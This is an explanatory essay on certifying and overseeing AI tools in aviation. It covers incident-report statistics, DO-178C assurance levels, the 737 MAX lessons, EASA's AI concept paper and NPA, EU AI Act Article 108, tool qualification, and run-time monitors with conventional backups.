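Incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which a pilot, dispatcher or mechanic relied on an AI tool are hard to find in the news or in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics have used this system since 1976 to report safety problems confidentially. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

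A lack of reports doesn't mean that AI tools rarely cause problems. A mechanic who gets a wrong torque value from a chatbot may never discover the error, or may not want to admit using an unapproved tool. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = times people use the tool × share of answers that are wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Two tools can produce the same number of error reports even if one gives ten times as many wrong answers. Suppose people consult a tool 100,000 times, 1% of its answers are wrong, users notice 20% of the errors, and they report 5% of those they notice. This produces 10 reports. A second tool, used just as often but wrong 10% of the time, would also produce 10 reports if users noticed only 2% of its errors and reported 5% of those. Users would miss 9,800 of the second tool's errors, compared with 800 of the first's.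 An increase in reports could mean that a tool has become worse, that more people are using it, or that users have become better at spotting mistakes.

Voluntary reports are more useful for showing how an error happens. A good report can describe what the person asked the AI, which fact the answer left out, why the answer seemed believable and who noticed the problem. One such account could help an airline change its training or software. However, the details come from the person involved, and NASA doesn't usually investigate them independently.

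An airline could better estimate how often a tool is wrong by logging questions and answers and having experts check a random sample against the manuals and the aircraft's records. This check would include errors that users never noticed. If the airline also logged what people did next, it could see how often someone caught a wrong answer before it affected an aircraft.

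## What regulators require before AI may be used

Regulators want evidence before they approve equipment on which safety depends, so they can't wait for an airline to sample an AI tool's answers in use. For conventional software, much of this evidence comes from the development process, in which engineers trace every piece of code to a written requirement. Engineers can't do this for behaviour that a model has learned from data, so regulators are working out what to accept instead. EASA has published a detailed answer, which was still a proposal in September 2026.

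### Severity, rates and assurance levels

The developer of an aircraft system starts by working out what would happen if each function failed, or operated when it shouldn't. An industry guide called ARP4754B describes this process for aircraft and their systems, and another, DO-178C, covers the software. The worst effect determines how rare the failure must be, and also the assurance level. The usual scheme for large airliners is:

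| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew that may not cope | 1 per 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 per 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work or inconvenience | 1 per 1,000 | D |
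| None | No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The rates cover failures such as broken wires and worn parts. Software errors have no numerical target, so engineers meet the assurance level instead. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and 26 for level D.

The limits also depend on the aircraft. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance accepts one catastrophic failure per million hours and level C software. Light aircraft crash much more often for other reasons, and affordable equipment can prevent some of those crashes.

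A simplified version of the autothrottle rule in the 2009 Turkish Airlines accident shows how tracing works. If the flaps are extended and the height is below 27 feet, the software cuts the engines to idle. An engineer links this requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: flaps extended below 27 feet, flaps extended above 27 feet, and flaps retracted below 27 feet. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements, and must explain or remove any code that no requirement covers.

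The software at Amsterdam could have passed all three tests. Its height reading of minus eight feet was below the 27-foot threshold, so the rule required it to cut the power. Tracing shows that software does what its designers specified, but not that they thought of every circumstance. Conventional certification doesn't solve the problem of unlisted facts either, but it leaves investigators a rule they can find and correct.

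### What the 737 MAX changed

The severity of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. That rating allowed Boeing to design MCAS around a single sensor.

In December 2020, after the two accidents, the US Congress changed certification by passing a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The law also called for more research on how pilots respond and gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree significantly.

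The same weakness could easily reappear with an AI adviser. A developer who assumes that pilots will notice bad advice can rate it as a minor failure, and then has to provide less evidence. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to test that assumption first.

### Behaviour that no requirement explains

Suppose a developer trains a neural network to find runways in camera images. The program that runs it consists mostly of short loops that multiply and add numbers. Engineers can trace these loops to requirements, and a single test image may execute nearly every line, which would produce an excellent result on a conventional coverage report. But whether the program recognises a runway in fog depends on millions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot trace any individual number to a requirement.

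*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, concludes that certification based on requirements is unsuitable for such systems. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, says more cautiously that developers may find it difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones.

Clear requirements are also harder to write for LLMs. "Detect a runway at least 20 metres wide from three miles away" is clear, even if nobody can trace it into the network. To make "Suggest the right steps in an emergency" equally clear, people would first have to agree on what is right in each emergency.

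### How much authority the AI has

EASA classifies AI applications by how much people hand over to the software. Its latest guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, came out on 3 June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, describes four levels, three of which have subdivisions.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
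|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background | Don't interact with it directly |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Make every decision |
| 2A | Carries out some actions to help with a person's goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 2B | Works with a person on a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Can step in from a distance when alerted |
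| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Take no part |

An adviser such as LeRAAT would be at Level 1B. If it also switched fuel pumps itself while the pilots watched, it would move to Level 2. Garmin's Autoland would probably be at Level 3 if it used AI.

The level of authority is separate from the assurance level. A Level 1 advisory system can still need a high assurance level if following its wrong advice could destroy the aircraft.

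### EASA's substitute for tracing

According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for developers to bound and manage the uncertainty. The developer declares the conditions in which the system is meant to work, then provides evidence of how it performs in them. The operational domain describes those conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in finer detail for the AI part. For the runway detector, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways, and the operational design domain might add the angle of the sun and the smallest size, in pixels, at which the network has to recognise a runway.

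Learning assurance is the evidence that the developer trained and tested the model properly. The developer specifies what data the model needs, collects and labels the data, and checks that they cover the declared conditions. After training, the developer tests the model on data kept out of training, then installs it on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the installed version may behave differently. EASA draws this process as a W, with one V for the data and learning and another for the implementation.

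This is a sensible replacement for tracing, but it brings back the problem of listing every relevant circumstance. If the declared conditions omit de-icing chemicals, nobody has to show that the training data include them. It is also much harder for the developer to program a check for conditions nobody thought to declare than a check that the temperature is within limits.

EASA also expects explanations suited to their readers. A pilot needs a short reason at the right moment, while engineers and investigators need a detailed technical record. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Developers must show that the person's role is realistic even in abnormal conditions, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system.

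At Level 3, there may be no one monitoring the system. Issue 03 proposes that a person instead oversee it remotely and intervene when alerted, or that an independent system monitor it.

### Where LLMs fit

EASA planned to include LLMs in its guidance eventually, but the previous issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), applied only to a narrower range of machine learning. The additions in Issue 03 include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

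*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the new issue also explicitly covers generative LLMs. The issue provides a way to use off-the-shelf models, but strictly limits how critical the application can be and requires careful evaluation of performance. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

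That exclusion doesn't rule out an LLM merely because it can do other tasks. EASA's scope is systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and an emergency adviser has a specific job even if its model was trained for almost everything. But declaring a narrow job only restricts what people may use the model for, and doesn't limit what it can output.

The limits on criticality make sense because off-the-shelf models are poorly suited to learning assurance. An avionics company that buys access to an LLM usually can't inspect its training data or show that the data are representative of flying. It can still test the finished adviser thoroughly, but those tests mostly measure performance and provide hardly any evidence about how the model learned.

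### Rules still in preparation

The concept papers aren't binding. EASA can, however, use Issue 02 as the basis for requirements in an individual certification project.

EASA began formal rulemaking with proposal NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning (learning from labelled and unlabelled examples, respectively). An LLM may not fall entirely within that scope, since developers often finish training one with reinforcement learning.

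EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued this proposal or responded to the comments on the first. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of rules that may need amending, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

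The EU's AI Act affects aviation mainly through the aviation rules that the European Commission writes. Under Article 108, when the Commission writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

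Article 108 originally changed six articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, added the same duty to seven more, covering matters such as aircrew, flight operations and aerodromes. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes all seven in full. The amending law's preamble, on EUR-Lex, specifies that these changes must not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. A manufacturer should therefore normally deal with EASA or a national aviation authority, not a separate AI regulator.

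Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An emergency adviser would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether a search assistant for mechanics would.

In 2024, the US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which does not set certification requirements. It favours introducing AI incrementally, starting with low-risk uses, and working within existing aviation requirements. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before delivery from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to approve because they change after they are tested.

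Both regulators have been waiting for a joint standard, called ARP6983 or ED-324, from the engineering association SAE and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. In June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gave the end of the year as the standard's planned publication date. A common standard would spare manufacturers preparing two sets of evidence, though regulators would still have to decide whether to accept the standard.

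The first candidates for European approval were much narrower than an LLM. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme had said that a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. Engineers can define fairly precisely what counts as another aircraft in a camera image, but not what counts as good advice.

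### An example: suggesting emergency steps

Suppose a company wants approval for an LLM that suggests emergency steps to the crew of one twin-engine airliner. The model receives live instrument readings and passages from the operating handbook. The pilots decide what to do and operate the controls, so the system is Level 1B.

Its failures differ in severity. If it gives no advice, the crew can use the ordinary checklist, and the effect is probably minor. If one engine fails and the model recommends shutting down the other, following the advice could be catastrophic. The company will want credit for the pilots' ability to catch such a mistake, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a crew consults the adviser once every 1,000 flight hours, 1% of its answers are dangerously wrong, and pilots follow 10% of those. The rate of dangerous actions is

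1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per million flight hours

This is ten times the limit for hazardous failures and 1,000 times the limit for catastrophic ones. To meet the catastrophic limit, no more than one answer in 100,000 could be dangerously wrong. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300,000 realistic tests without a dangerous answer. If pilots followed half of the wrong answers instead of a tenth, it would take five times as many tests.

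The company could declare conditions like these:

- one aircraft type, with listed modifications and the current handbook
- flight above 10,000 feet, when the crew has some time
- 60 named procedures, with one failure at a time
- complete instrument data and questions in English

Ordinary software could check most of these conditions and tell the crew to use the checklist when one isn't met. For evidence, the company would need thousands of test scenarios, including odd but harmless readings, missing data and unusually worded questions. It would also need simulator trials with and without the adviser, in which researchers sometimes insert wrong advice to see whether pilots catch it. Each answer should display the handbook page and the age of the data behind it. The company would have to freeze the approved version, repeat tests after any change, keep records for investigators and monitor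 performance in service.

The list of conditions looks precise, but it leaves a great deal open. If just 20 other circumstances can each be present or absent, such as ice, smoke or a sick passenger, the number of possible situations is

60 × 2²⁰ ≈ 63 million

Many of these are impossible or unimportant, but someone has to identify which ones. Language is harder still because it has no equivalent of a temperature range. "There was smoke, but it's stopped" and "There was smoke, but the fan's stopped" are similar sentences that call for different responses. A program that checks whether a question resembles those already tested might accept both.

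The company could make approval easier by narrowing the conditions, for example by excluding double failures. But this may make the adviser much less useful, because crews already have a good checklist for a single listed failure and need contextual reasoning much more when two failures interact.

Developers are already exploring similar products. EASA reported in September 2025 that the Lufthansa Group was investigating an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant under a partnership with the agency. A year later, according to AVweb, EASA shortlisted a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI for an award. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. Helping a crew compare options is easier to justify than recommending one, but a comparison can still omit a fact that would change the crew's decision.

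### When a tool may escape qualification

Many AI tools never become part of an aircraft, such as those engineers use to write code or mechanics use to search manuals. Qualification is the process of showing that such a tool is reliable enough for its purpose. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification appropriate to the risk.

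The same principle applies to conventional software. Engineers often use an unqualified compiler, the program that turns their code into machine instructions, because they test the compiled result anyway. An LLM that drafts code could be acceptable for the same reason if engineers reviewed and tested the draft as rigorously as they would a colleague's work. If an airline used an LLM to decide which inspections mechanics could skip, nobody would independently check the aircraft, so the exemption wouldn't apply.

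A check that starts from an AI assistant's answer instead of the manual can miss what the answer left out. For example, a mechanic who confirmed only the steps listed by Ha and colleagues' assistant could have missed the one it omitted.

Selection tools raise the same issue on a larger scale. Suppose software flags 50 of 10,000 reports as important. Reading those 50 reveals the false alarms but none of the important reports the software rejected. If a safety officer reads 300 randomly chosen rejects and finds nothing important, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of rejects that are important is still about 1%, or roughly 100 of the 9,950. Checking every rejection would require reading all the reports, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

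Independence can also erode. An exemption that was justified when reviewers were careful may no longer be justified after a year of good answers.

### Monitors and simpler backups

If engineers can't verify the AI well enough, they can use run-time assurance, with a monitor and a simpler backup that they can verify. For example, a learned autopilot might choose the most efficient path while a conventional program checks the aircraft's height above the terrain and makes it climb if it gets too low.

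The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to recover. The monitor and the AI also must not rely on the same sensor, because a false height reading could mislead both. If they are sufficiently independent, ARP4754B can allow the AI a lower assurance level than the function would otherwise need, while the monitor and backup must meet the highest level.

Monitors catch only the hazards that someone specified. Suppose a learned system would produce a dangerous output once every 1,000 hours, and the specified hazards cover 99% of those outputs. Even a perfect monitor with a perfect backup would leave

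1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 per 100,000 hours

This is 10,000 times the catastrophic limit, and programming the monitor better wouldn't reduce it. Meeting the limit would require the specified hazards to cover all but one in a million dangerous outputs.

Monitors therefore suit flight control better than advice. A monitor can catch many dangerous flight paths by checking height, speed and distance from other aircraft. For the emergency adviser, a monitor could block any suggestion to shut down the only working engine. It could also block a suggestion to use an airport with a closed runway, if it had the notices. But it would probably pass an answer that omitted the cowl flaps or misidentified the ill passenger. The adviser's backup is the ordinary checklist, which works only if the crew has time to start it.

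### Too strict, too loose or aimed at the wrong property

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes concern that complying with these rules could require significant investment and slow development. Another objection is that certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might cause but not the accidents it might prevent. A system that caused one fatal accident and prevented five could fail certification, although passengers would be safer with it.

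EASA partly accepts this argument in Issue 03. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that the required assurance level could drop by one step for a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case. These limits seem wise because a trial that includes no ordinary flights, like the one at Telluride, can easily exaggerate a benefit.

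EASA noted in 2024 that high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge. Such systems are easier to inspect, but they are also more likely to fail in circumstances nobody listed. A rule that favours them may make failures easier to explain, but it isn't obvious whether it would reduce accidents.

The rules are also arguably too loose. The AI levels depend on who formally makes the decision, but a tired pilot who accepts every recommendation has handed over much of that authority in practice. A Level 1 adviser could then have more influence than a Level 2 system that its crew watches closely. EASA's insistence on a realistic human role could correct for this if it requires measurements of how often crews catch wrong advice, not just a statement that the pilot remains responsible.

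In an EASA survey, a strong majority of aviation professionals wanted robust regulation of AI. Respondents rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical AI uses at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two thirds rejected at least one. These answers show what the industry will tolerate, but they don't help decide whether a particular requirement is too strict.

A deeper objection is that the rules test for the wrong property. They require a system to perform well in declared conditions, but contextual reasoning matters most when conditions differ from those declared. Regulators examine pilots in a sample of difficult situations, have them fly under supervision, and retest them regularly, without demanding a list of every situation they can handle. Project Bluebird's examination applies this approach to software.

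Licensing an AI system like a pilot would more directly test the ability that matters. But examiners can test only a few situations, and they rely on general experience of people to predict how a candidate who passes will behave in the rest. That prediction is less reliable for an LLM, which can do well in an exam and then declare that an emergency is over while the fire warning is still on. An exam could supplement the evidence EASA requires, particularly if it included unlisted situations and changed each time, but it would be a poor replacement.
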